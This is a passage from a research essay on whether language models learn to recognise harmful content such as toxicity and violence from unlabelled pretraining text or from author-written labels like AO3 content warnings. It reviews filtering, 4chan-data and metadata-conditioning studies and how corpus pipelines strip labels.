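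Schick and colleagues also found that GPT-2 XL responded to sentences much like content labels. They put a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat" before a prompt, noted which next words became more probable, and suppressed those words when the model continued the original prompt. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke abuse, the average rate of the six attributes fell from 39.4% to 28.8% with a mild version of the method and to 17.6% with a strong one. This could work only if the sentence pushed GPT-2 XL toward the content it described, so the model had learned some of p(text | label) from web pages to which no researcher had added labels. People do write such sentences above texts on the web, though, and GPT-2's training data presumably included some of them. The experiment shows that raw web text is enough for a crude kind of steering, but not whether the labels already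 in that text were responsible.

### Taking toxic text away

If a model learns about harm from harmful text, removing that text should make the model worse at recognising harm. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 and on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, after removing documents that Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored above a toxicity threshold. The researchers did not add the scores to the text. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled sets of offensive and hateful posts and tested it on new posts from the same sets. They also measured how often the models wrote toxic text.

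The results for C4, as changes from the model trained on everything, were:

| Documents removed | Documents kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

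The last row is an inverse filter, which removes the mildest documents and so raises the share of toxic ones. The model trained with it identified toxicity best on all four tests. The heaviest filter against toxic documents halved toxic generation but reduced the model's ability to identify toxicity by only about a twentieth. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a set of deliberately difficult examples, where the score in the hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On Social Bias Frames, a set of offensive posts, the score fell only from 91.2 to 89.4.

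The heaviest filter also removed 39% of the documents, so the model may have done worse simply because it had less text. Two comparisons suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The inverse filter improved identification even though it also removed text. And removing books from the Pile, which were 7% of the data and its most toxic part, lowered identification by 1.3%, whereas removing code and mathematics, 19% of the data, raised it by 0.2%. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, and their two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test, though the averages nearly match. The small differences in the table could therefore be noise, but the 5.2% drop is probably too large to be.

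This experiment introduced labels during fine-tuning, after pretraining, so it measures how well pretraining prepares a model to learn them. Even the most heavily filtered model averaged 84 out of 100 after fine-tuning, compared with 89 for the unfiltered one, so a modest number of labelled examples can make up for most of what filtering removes.

### A direction for toxicity

The fine-tuning would be easy if the pretrained model already represented toxicity in a simple way. A common hypothesis is that models represent many concepts linearly, as directions in the space of their activations. In *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) looked for such directions in BERT, an older Google model. They used a toxicity classifier to find the offending words in a sentence, such as "idiot" in "you're a complete idiot", and blanked them out.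 They then subtracted BERT's representation of the blanked sentence from that of the original, repeated this for many sentences, and extracted the few directions that the differences had in common. Removing those directions left almost no toxic representations, and the method worked across several sets of comments. BERT had learned these directions without toxicity labels in pretraining, and the researchers needed labels only to find them.

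How clear such a direction is may depend on how often the concept appears in the pretraining text. Merullo and colleagues showed something similar for facts in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). They found that a linear formula better captures the relation between two terms, such as John Lennon being the lead singer of The Beatles, when the terms occur more often in the pretraining text. If the same is true of toxicity, its direction would be clearer in a model trained on more toxic text.

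### Adding 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this, first in a toy model. A network often has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so some directions must overlap. For each feature i with a direction vᵢ of length one, they defined its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = the maximum, over all other features j, of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

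An entanglement of zero means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and an entanglement of one means it points the same way as another direction or exactly opposite to it. Entanglement matters because pushing the model along one direction also shifts every feature that overlaps with it.

Li and colleagues trained the toy model, a four-layer network with four-dimensional activations, on sequences from three random processes. Each process had four distinct sequences, for twelve features in total. With twelve directions in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by at least √(8/44) ≈ 0.43. When one process supplied only a little of the training data, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share rose, their entanglement fell toward the average of the other features, about 0.8. The researchers used the rare process to represent toxicity in a filtered dataset,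 but this is only an analogy, since short random sequences are far simpler than toxic text.

They then trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, this design avoids the loss of data that complicates filtering experiments. They trained two models on each mixture and added no labels to the text.

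To see what the models had learned, Li and colleagues used ToxiGen, a set of hateful and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. They fed 8,960 statements to the model trained without 4chan data and the one trained with 25% 4chan data, and recorded every attention head's activations at the last token. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another, and OLMo-1B has 384 of them. For each head, they trained a probe on four-fifths of the statements to predict whether human raters had found a statement toxic, then tested it on the rest.

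Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 4chan (p = 0.0002). The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points, so the average gain was about one point with 4chan making up a quarter of the training text. Li and colleagues put more weight on the best heads, because the model with 4chan had more heads with especially high accuracy. The test appears to treat the heads as the sample, but heads in one network are not independent, so we can infer little from the p-value about how reliably two newly trained models would differ.

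As the 4chan share rose, the models also got steadily better at classifying ToxiGen statements as toxic or not when given four worked examples in the prompt. Their general knowledge hardly changed. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was 31.2% without 4chan, 32.8% at a share of 20% and 31.4% at 25%.

### Toxicity after correction

Before any correction, the models trained on more 4chan text generally wrote more toxic text. Li and colleagues tried to reduce this toxicity mainly through inference-time intervention, which finds the 30 attention heads whose activations best reveal toxicity and shifts those activations in the non-toxic direction while the model writes. They also call this steering, but it uses no label in the text. They compared it with a written instruction to be respectful, fine-tuning on good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains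 a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Perspective API scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The table compares clean data with the 10% mixture, on prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), the set that Gehman and colleagues built.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean data | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
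| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak intervention | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong intervention | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained on 4chan data ended up less toxic after every correction. The strong intervention overstates this advantage, though, because it also did more damage to that model's ability to predict ordinary text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model after the medium intervention (loss 2.85) and the clean model after the strong one (2.88). The 4chan model is then much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3).

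Toxicity after intervention was lowest at a 4chan share of 10%. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. Detection kept improving up to 25%, so between 10% and 25% the models became better at recognising toxicity but harder to correct.

Li and colleagues also tried the two labelling methods of Prabhumoye and colleagues. Labels in English gave scores of 19.0 on ToxiGen and 30.1 on RTP, and numerical labels gave 22.0 and 28.3. The 4chan model with weak intervention beat both methods on both tests, at a lower loss. This does not establish that plain text works better than labels, because both the training text and the correction changed, and the correction itself depends on labelled examples to find the right heads and directions. The study has no model trained on labelled 4chan text and no intervention on a model trained with labels. It also compares what the models wrote,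 which is indirect evidence about what they recognise.

### Is it the toxicity or the forum?

4chan differs from C4 in slang, length and subject as well as in abuse, and any of these differences might have helped. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful control. The researchers took OLMo-1B near the end of its pretraining on toxicity-filtered text and mixed Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter into the last four billion tokens. One model trained on the full documents, and another trained only on the sentences that a classifier rated non-toxic. A third received the full documents but, through loss masking, wasn't trained to predict the sentences that might be toxic.

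The researchers then trained probes to detect toxicity in human-rated online comments. Training the model on the full documents improved detection over the original model, and loss masking improved it further. Training on only the non-toxic Reddit sentences brought no improvement, so familiarity with Reddit does not explain the gain. In a smaller experiment, detection kept improving as the toxic text increased from 20 million to 320 million tokens. A model can therefore learn about abuse by reading it and predicting the harmless words that come next.

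Those harmless words may matter a good deal, because people sometimes answer an insult online with an objection. A reply such as "that's disgusting" works rather like a label after the text. The model trained on only the non-toxic sentences may have received some of the same objections without the insults they answered. If so, the result fits the idea that models learn from harmful text paired with people's judgments of it, which is close to the case for labels. This is a guess about the mechanism, since Wang, Finlayson and colleagues did not separate replies from other text.

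### Recognising what a model has not read

A model can sometimes detect a subject even when its training text contained little about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a classifier to remove medical content from pretraining text, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Yet probes on these models could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on models trained with the medical text, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

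The probes did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models distinguish what they have trained on from what they have not, so all medical text looks equally unfamiliar to them. That distinction is enough for some purposes. After training to refuse health questions, a model that had never seen the medical tokens refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and it did not refuse ordinary requests noticeably more often.

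They do not expect toxicity to work this way, because toxic text mostly consists of words that a model has already met in harmless contexts, so unfamiliarity is a poor sign that a text is toxic. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out text related to biological threats, makes a similar distinction. Filtering seems to work durably against scientific knowledge but not against toxicity, where it has sometimes left safety-trained models easier to attack. Stories are probably more like toxic text than medical text in this respect, because a murder scene has the same kitchens, cars and knives as other fiction.

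The medical result also suggests that a yes-or-no test for harmful text could mislead, since a model could pass by detecting that the text is unusual without recognizing the kind of harm. AO3's warnings distinguish between violence, rape and a character's death, so a test of what models learn from them would have to require the model to identify which kind of harm a text contains.

### What "the text alone" still contains

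These studies show that models can learn to recognise some harm from text that nobody deliberately labelled, but not that labels add nothing. A model might learn most of this ability from stories and arguments and still gain something from a header that names the content.

None of the studies removed the labels that people had already written, so "unlabelled" means only that the researchers added no labels of their own. Web text contains warnings, age notices and forum names, as well as millions of pages where people discuss harm and give their opinions of it. Filters probably remove many labelled pages, but Longpre and colleagues did not compare pages that had labels with similar pages that lacked them. The 4chan and Reddit experiments added abuse together with whatever people said about it.

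The tests also took place after any harm had already appeared in the text. The probes on OLMo-1B read the last token of a statement, and Schick and colleagues asked their question after the complete sentence. The claim that text alone teaches models to forecast harm still relies mainly on the theoretical argument from next-word prediction.

A cleaner experiment would pretrain several models from scratch on the same stories and the same general web text, and change only the labels:

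| Version | What happens to the authors' labels |
|---|---|
| Original | Each story keeps its own header |
| Deleted | The headers go, and neutral text makes up the missing tokens |
| Shuffled | Each story gets the header of another story |

The shuffled version is needed because deleting the headers also deletes their vocabulary. When the headers are shuffled, "Graphic Depictions of Violence" appears just as often as in the original but carries no information about the story below it. The researchers would then test all three models on unlabelled stories from another source, using both whole works and openings alone. If the model trained on the original text did best, the pairing of label and story would have taught it something that the stories did not. If all three did equally well, the text would have been enough, at least at that scale. If the models trained on the original and shuffled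 versions tied and both beat the one trained without headers, the benefit would have come from seeing the words, whatever story they were attached to.

Researchers could train a second set of models without the pages that discuss harm, using a classifier like that of Mendu and colleagues to find them. Labels might matter much more to a model that cannot learn the names of harms anywhere else.

Deleting the labels would be the hard part, because authors also warn readers in notes between chapters, and commenters mention the death in chapter nine. Any labels left in the "deleted" version would make it more like the original, so careless cleaning would bias the experiment toward finding that labels do not matter.

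## The case that real labels are too scarce or too detached to matter

On the third view, AO3's headers matter little because few models are trained on text where a header appears directly above its story. Corpus developers collect web pages, extract the prose, discard much of it and cut the rest into pieces. Any of these steps can separate a story from its header or remove both.

What we know about human-written labels comes from how developers build corpora, so it bears on how many labels reach the pretraining text, but not on what a model learns from them.

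### Collecting the page

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, which included AO3's stories for years. The Organization for Transformative Works, the non-profit that runs AO3, explained in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* (May 2023) that it had added code in December 2022 asking Common Crawl not to scrape the site again. Common Crawl tells site owners to make this request in robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should leave alone. A crawler that complies collects neither the header nor the story.

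The request does not affect older copies, and the organization said it could not remove AO3's content from existing datasets. C4 comes from an April 2019 snapshot. FineWeb combines 96 snapshots going back to 2013, most of them older than the request. People have also seen signs of fan fiction in trained models. The Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* describes a writing tool built on GPT-3 that could produce details of the "Omegaverse", an erotic trope popular in fan fiction. Wikis and news articles also explain the trope, so this is weak evidence that the model was trained on the stories and no evidence that it was trained on their headers.

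Newer stories are less likely to be in Common Crawl. AO3 had 7.9 million public works in August 2021 and about 18 million works in total by November 2026, according to Minkel (2026), in *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions*, so a large part of today's archive went up after the request. But scrapers can ignore robots.txt, and Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) found in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* that they comply selectively. Common Crawl also warns that other crawlers falsely use its crawler's name. AO3 limits how fast a visitor can request pages, but its operators don't try to block all scraping because that would also stop search engines and fans who back up stories.

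Authors on AO3 can protect a story further by restricting it to registered users, which hides both the label and the text. Many did so after April 2025, when somebody published a scrape of every unrestricted work in a long range of AO3 ID numbers, as Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou* recounts. AO3's operators recommend restriction as some protection against large-scale scraping, though it does not stop every scraper.

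Crawlers may also miss explicit stories. According to AO3, a visitor who opens a work rated "Mature", "Explicit" or "Not Rated" first sees a notice about adult content and has to press "Yes, Continue". The corpus that Wiegmann and colleagues collected includes hundreds of thousands of works with sexual content, so scrapers built for the site can get past the notice. It is unclear whether a general-purpose crawler gets the story or only the notice. If it gets only the notice, a pretraining corpus built from its crawl would lack the stories with the strongest ratings.

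Stories also reach the web through copies that AO3's robots.txt does not cover. AO3 went offline on October 29, 2026 after a security incident and returned on November 15. Minkel describes how readers shared folders of downloaded stories and put up mirror sites in the meantime. *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It* (Cole, 2026) reports that one clone sold audiobooks of scraped stories until authors sent it 2,000 takedown notices in a day. Files from AO3's download button have the rating and warnings at the front, so a shared folder may preserve them, but an audiobook includes them only if someone chose to have them read aloud.

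### Extracting the text

A web page's HTML has a head, which contains information for software, and a body, which contains what the browser displays. Google's "rating" tag belongs in the head, as do PICS labels when a site owner puts them in the page. Programs that extract text for training take it from the body, so they keep an adult page's text but drop its tag. Even if every site owner used the tag correctly, it would not appear in the extracted text used to train a model.

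Developers could put these labels back, because Common Crawl publishes separate metadata files that include the tags from each page's head. They could turn an "adult" tag into a line of text above the page, but the pipelines for C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb and Dolma do not do this.

Visible labels have a better chance of reaching the training text, though still not a good one. RefinedWeb, a corpus that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, and FineWeb both rely on trafilatura, a program that tries to keep a page's main text and remove its menus and other surroundings. AO3's header, a block of short fields and links between the site's menu and the story, looks much like the material trafilatura is meant to remove, although nobody seems to have published a test of whether it does.

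C4 and Dolma started from cruder extracts that keep more of the page, but their developers then applied a rule that is worse for labels. C4 keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop or a closing quotation mark, and Dolma drops paragraphs that do not end in punctuation. Labels such as "Graphic Depictions of Violence", "Explicit" and "Major Character Death" have no full stop after them, so the rule removes the header and keeps most of the story. It would keep a warning that an author wrote as a sentence, such as "This chapter contains a graphic death." FineWeb's developers left the rule out because it deleted about 30% of their text.

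A scrape made for AO3 avoids this problem because its author knows where the labels are. Wiegmann and colleagues saved each page's HTML and extracted the chapters and metadata together. A scrape from April 2025 also includes both. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, by nyuuzyou, lists about 12.6 million works, with the rating and warnings in a "metadata" field and the story in a "text" field. Joining the two takes a line of code, but a developer who loads only the "text" field, as is usual in pretraining, gets millions of stories without their ratings or warnings. The card's list of fields has no entry for Additional Tags, though its summary mentions tags. The hosting site has disabled access to the dataset after a copyright complaint.

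### Filtering by address, word and sentence

Developers usually try to remove pornography before training, and blocking whole sites takes the least computation. RefinedWeb excluded 4.6 million domains and also scored web addresses by the words in them. FineWeb also uses a blocklist of addresses. Blocking a site removes its labels along with its text, and it works best on sites that identify themselves clearly. Google advises site owners to group explicit pages under their own subdomain, which makes those pages easier to block. It is unclear whether these blocklists include AO3.

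C4's developers instead deleted any page containing a banned word such as "sex", so AO3's warning "Underage Sex" would be enough to get a whole page deleted. If the punctuation rule ran first, it would delete the warning, and the story might survive if it contained no banned words. In either case, a model trained on C4 would not see the warning together with the story. The word list also removes pages that merely discuss sexual content, including reviews that warn about it.

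Filters that work on single sentences can instead remove the harmful text but keep the label. If a developer filtered a story under a violence warning this way, as Wang, Finlayson and colleagues filtered Reddit documents for one of their models, the model would read the warning and then a story with its worst sentences missing. It would learn that the warning predicts less violence than it does. This is arguably worse for the first view than losing the header, because the model learns a wrong association instead of none.

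Deduplication can also remove labels whose consistent wording should make them easy to learn. Developers remove repeated text so that a model does not memorise it, and C4 keeps only one copy of any run of three sentences that occurs more than once. If a site put "This work is for adults. It contains violence. Please leave if you are under 18." above thousands of stories, C4's rule would keep the notice above only one of them. The rule matters more for notices on blogs and forums than for AO3's header fields, which are not sentences.

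### Cutting the story into sequences

Models train on sequences of fixed length, so long documents are split. Works on AO3 average 7,400 words, or roughly 10,000 tokens. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, a work of that length fills two and part of a third, and only the first contains the header with the label. The label therefore cannot help the model predict the text in the other two.

Even this assumes that every work begins at the start of a sequence. Developers often join documents end to end and cut the result every 4,096 tokens, so a work can begin anywhere. For a work at least as long as a sequence, the header then shares its sequence with 2,048 tokens of story on average. For a shorter work of T tokens, the average is

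T − T² / (2 × 4,096)

The table applies this to three lengths, not counting the header's tokens. The longest is the cutoff for the longest 1% of works in the archive.

| Work | Words | Tokens | Story in the header's sequence, if the work starts a sequence | Story in the header's sequence, if it starts anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2,200 | 3,000 | 100% | 63% |
| Mean | 7,400 | 10,000 | 41% | 20% |
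| Top 1% | 93,000 | 126,000 | 3% | 2% |

Half of AO3's works are short enough to fit into a single sequence with their headers, which is a real objection to the third view. However, a model trains on tokens, and most of the tokens are in longer works. The shorter half of the archive has about 3.95 million works of at most 2,200 words each, so it contains at most 8.7 billion of the archive's 58 billion words, or 15%. The longest 1% of works contain at least an eighth of the words.

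The position of the harm also matters. In a 10,000-token story with a death near the end, the header and the death are in different training sequences. The model can still learn how stories labeled "Major Character Death" tend to open, which is relevant to forecasting, but it would have to learn what the label refers to from shorter stories or other text.

Two things reduce this problem. AO3 normally displays a long work one chapter at a time and repeats the header at the top of each chapter's page. A crawler that collects those pages separately therefore gets a copy of the header with every chapter, and chapters are much shorter than whole works. A scraper that joins the chapters into one document loses this advantage. Training sequences have also become longer. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, then extended them to 128,000 for about 800 billion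 of its more than 15 trillion training tokens. A novel at the 93,000-word threshold would just fit into one of those longer sequences with its header.

By contrast, CTRL's source codes were never more than 512 tokens away from the text they described, and Korbak and colleagues labelled each sentence. Both designs show what labels can do when a developer keeps them close to the text, so applying the results to AO3's headers requires assuming that distance makes little difference.

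### How many labels remain

Nobody seems to have published a count of author-assigned warnings or ratings in C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb or Dolma. We can estimate how large the supply could be from AO3, whose 58 billion words in 2021 come to about 78 billion tokens. FineWeb has about 15 trillion tokens, so the entire archive would make up roughly 0.5% of a corpus that size. Works with the violence warning were 7.3% of the archive. If they were of average length, they would supply about one in every 2,600 tokens of that corpus.

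Models can learn from labels even when they are rare. Models learn a great deal from Wikipedia, and AO3 has roughly ten times as many words as the English edition. If developers kept all of AO3 with its headers, a large model would probably have enough labeled text to learn what the fixed warnings mean.

The third view is stronger once we include the losses. If, for illustration, one in a hundred of the 571,525 works with a violence warning survived with its header attached, there would be about 5,700 examples scattered through trillions of tokens. As a loose comparison, Gehman and colleagues' machine-assigned toxicity token had only a small effect even after a training stage of about 150,000 documents.

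A proper count would be fairly easy. Search tools for training corpora, such as infini-gram, can count an exact phrase across trillions of tokens. Someone could search for "Graphic Depictions of Violence" and inspect a sample of the matches, because the phrase also occurs in help pages, complaints and discussions of AO3's rules. The useful figure is how often the phrase appears in the same training sequence as the story it describes. Commercial developers would have to search their own data, since outsiders cannot search most of it.

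### Labels without the story

The best reply to the third view is that a model can learn from a label without seeing it above a story. Reviews, recommendations and arguments about what deserves a warning use the same labels to describe a work without including its text. They are mostly complete sentences on ordinary sites, so many of the steps that remove headers leave them in.

Some posts about labels define them more precisely than any header could. According to AO3's own post about ratings and warnings, the "Major Character Death" warning applies if a character is a major presence in the story and dead by the end, but not if the character returns in a later chapter that the author has already posted. It also covers a story about grief in which the death happened before the first page. A model could need hundreds of labelled stories to learn these boundaries, which the post gives in a few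 sentences.

The SCP Wiki, a collaborative fiction site, has a similar page. Its *Adult Content Warning Guide* gives different warnings to articles that discuss sex and articles that depict it. It also says that an article can need the sexual assault warning without being sexually explicit, since it may discuss an assault without describing it. A model trained on the guide can learn the distinction without training on any of the articles.

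Knowing a definition doesn't guarantee recognising an example, though. A person can know what counts as graphic violence and still misjudge a scene that only hints at it. The difference may be small for short texts, since the larger models Schick and colleagues tested could apply a word like "threat" to a finished sentence. But a story's opening may contain nothing the definition covers.

Reviews and plot summaries might do more than content labels to teach a model to anticipate harm. A reviewer may write that a novel begins as a gentle comedy about two brothers and ends with one killing the other. The opening, the ending and the judgement are then within a few dozen tokens of each other, so splitting the text into training sequences is unlikely to separate them. A model that reads many summaries could learn which kinds of beginning tend to lead to which kinds of harm, while in the novels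 themselves it would rarely see the two together. No experiment has tested this conjecture.

The weakness of the idea is that a summary states what a story only suggests. The reviewer writes "an abusive husband", while the novel's first chapter shows a woman checking the time and moving a cup back to its usual place. The model has to recognise that scene as a sign of abuse before anything it learned from summaries can help. That knowledge might not carry over to stories, just as CTRL's knowledge of star ratings did not carry over directly to novels. If it doesn't, stories with their own headers would still offer something that discussion cannot replace.

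## What labels before or after a document change in the model

Suppose a label does survive next to its story. What the model learns from it depends on whether the label is a cue, which the model reads and uses to predict other words, or an answer, which the model has to produce itself. A label at the end is an answer, because the model has to work it out from the text. A label in front is mainly a cue, since the model can learn little about predicting it except how common it is. Loss masking removes even that task and leaves only the text to predict:

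loss = −log p(text | label)

When a label is masked from the loss, training still changes how the model processes it, because the label affects the model's errors on later words. But training never rewards the model for predicting the label itself.

Headers on raw web pages are labels that come before the text. Nobody has marked them as labels, so they are left unmasked and the model is trained to predict them. An AO3 header has several fields, so after the rating "Explicit" the model has to predict the warnings that follow. It can learn from this which ratings and warnings go together, but it makes these predictions before seeing any of the story.

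Researchers masked the labels placed before documents in most of the experiments below. These labels were web addresses or machine-assigned labels for topic and quality. None described harm, so applying the results to ratings and warnings is an inference.

### Web addresses as cues

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, above its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, the cooldown. They call this method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". They excluded the domain names from the training loss because, in early trials, training the model to predict them slightly lowered its test scores.

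A web address differs from a warning or a classifier's score because nobody chose it to describe the page. It can still indicate what the page contains, because pages from one site tend to resemble each other.

The main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM, a filtered web corpus. It averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, against 55.7% for a model trained on the same amount of text without addresses. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. Models of other sizes gained less, with 0.2 points at 600 million parameters and 0.6 points at 3 and 8 billion. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. They repeated the last tenth of ordinary training on three different samples of text, and the average varied by about 0.1 points, but this leaves out any variation from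 the first nine tenths.

Without the cooldown, a model that had seen an address above every page averaged only 50.3% when tested without addresses, because it had come to depend on them. Leaving one page in ten unlabelled throughout training avoided most of this drop, and the model averaged 56.4%. Labels on the open web are unlikely to create a similar problem, because unlabelled stories there presumably far outnumber labelled ones.

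### Steering with an address

Gao and colleagues tested whether a web address could make a model's output less toxic. They drew 4,096 short samples each from MeCo and an ordinary model and scored them with Detoxify, following Korbak and colleagues. Starting the samples with en.wikipedia.org lowered the average toxicity score of both models, and MeCo's fell more. The ordinary model without the address was several times more likely to produce toxic output than MeCo with it.

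Nobody had labelled the ordinary model's training text, but web pages often mention Wikipedia's address in links and citations, so the model had presumably learned from them what sort of prose goes with that address. Its response fits the view that ordinary text already teaches models a good deal about labels.

Putting a web address before a question also affected how well MeCo answered. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 60.9% after www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% after boards.4chan.org. It scored 54.7% with no address, so most of the gap came from the trivia site raising the score. On three sets of science questions, the 4chan address lowered the score by 0.6 to 2.9 points. The model had apparently learned to associate the forum with worse answers, but these tests did not measure whether it also associated the forum with abuse.

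### Does the wording of a label matter?

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", so pages from the same site still shared a label, but the label had no meaning. The average stayed at 56.7%, so the wording of the label made no measurable difference. The model benefited from labels that grouped pages by site.

The size of the groups did matter. When the label was only the last part of the domain name, such as "org", the average fell to 56.2%. Short topic labels written by a language model, such as "Technology leader biography", did nearly as well as addresses, at 56.6%, but producing them took about as much computing time as training the model.

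Steering seems to work differently. The researchers invented a suitable web address for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com, which raised MeCo's average from 56.7% to 57.2% but the ordinary model's by only 0.1 points. MeCo had never seen the invented addresses, so their effect must have come from the words in them. This wouldn't work for a model trained with random strings as labels, because a new string would carry no meaning.

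This suggests that a random code could replace the content warning "Graphic Depictions of Violence" without reducing the general benefit of grouping violent stories together. But recognition requires a name that connects the group to the rest of the model's training text, which a random code would not provide. Human-written labels provide that connection because their words also appear in reviews, news reports and arguments.

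Warnings can also distinguish between stories from the same site, which the site's address cannot do. FanFiction.Net, a large fan fiction archive, is the fifth most common address in DCLM, with about one page in every 675. A violence warning would separate a murder story on the site from a gentle comedy.

### Topics and quality scores

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared web addresses with machine-assigned labels. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. One label was a classifier's score for a page's educational value, and the other gave the page's topic and format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article", with 24 options for each. They put the label in front, masked it, and left it out for one document in ten throughout training. When a document spanned several training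 sequences, they repeated the label in each, so it was never far from the text it described.

Only addresses sped up learning. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained on full addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests, against 46.7% for ordinary pretraining. It matched the ordinary model's result at 100 billion tokens after training on 60 billion. With no examples in the prompt, its lead shrank to 0.2 points. Quality scores and topics brought no improvement in either case. Combining quality scores with addresses was worse than ordinary pretraining, averaging 46.1% with five examples.

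The researchers also tried MeCo's schedule and got 46.7%, the same as ordinary pretraining. They suggest that differences in data, models and testing software may explain why it brought no improvement. So a second laboratory has confirmed that addresses can help, but not that a cooldown is the best way to use them.

Topics were much more useful for steering. The researchers exaggerated the effect of a label by adjusting the model's raw score for each possible next token:

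adjusted score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

When γ is 1, this is the same as putting the label in the prompt, and a higher value gives the label more weight. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated continuations of health and history prompts from 1 to 10. On the health prompts, the model trained with topics averaged 8.01 with no label and 9.07 with a suitable label and γ at 1.5. The ordinary model's average fell from 7.75 to 7.66. The label can also override the prompt. Given a fashion label and a γ of 2, the model trained with topics wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

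So a label can steer a model very well but add nothing to what the model learns in general, which is another reason for caution about the toxicity tokens.

The same adjustment contains a possible detector, although Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi used it only to steer. If we add up the difference in log probability with and without the label over a whole text, we get

log p(text | label) − log p(text) = log p(label | text) − log p(label)

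by Bayes' rule. A positive total means that the text makes the label more likely than it was before. The model can estimate p(text) because it trained on some documents without labels. Someone could therefore test a story for one label with two passes through the model, without trying every alternative label. Small errors would still accumulate over a long story, as they do in other uses of Bayes' rule.

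### Coarse and fine labels, before and after the text

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of label positions. It used the same corpus, model size and number of tokens as the earlier study, but tested finer versions of the labels and put each kind either before or after the text. The coarse quality score was 3, 4 or 5, and the fine one ranged from 25 to 50. The coarse topic and format labels each came from a list of 24 options, while a language model wrote the fine ones as short phrases, such as "quantum physics, research paper". The researchers masked labels placed before the text and trained the model to predict those placed after it.

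The table gives the average score on nine tests, with 46.7% for ordinary pretraining:

| Label | Possible values | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full web address | Unlimited | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Coarse quality score | 3 | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Fine quality score | 26 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Coarse topic and format | 576 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Fine topic and format | Unlimited | 47.3% | 47.3% |

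When placed before the text, addresses and fine quality scores let the model match the result of ordinary training on 100 billion tokens after 60 billion, and fine topics let it do so after 80 billion. Among labels placed after the text, fine topics and coarse quality scores worked best, and both let the model match that result after 80 billion tokens.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues conclude that a label placed before a document has to be fine-grained to help. The number of possible values cannot fully explain the results, because quality scores with 26 values (at most log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits) helped, while coarse topic labels with 576 combinations of topic and format (up to 9.2 bits) did not. The differences are also small and uneven across benchmarks. CommonsenseQA alone accounts for more than half of the advantage of fine labels over coarse ones in this position, for both quality and topic.

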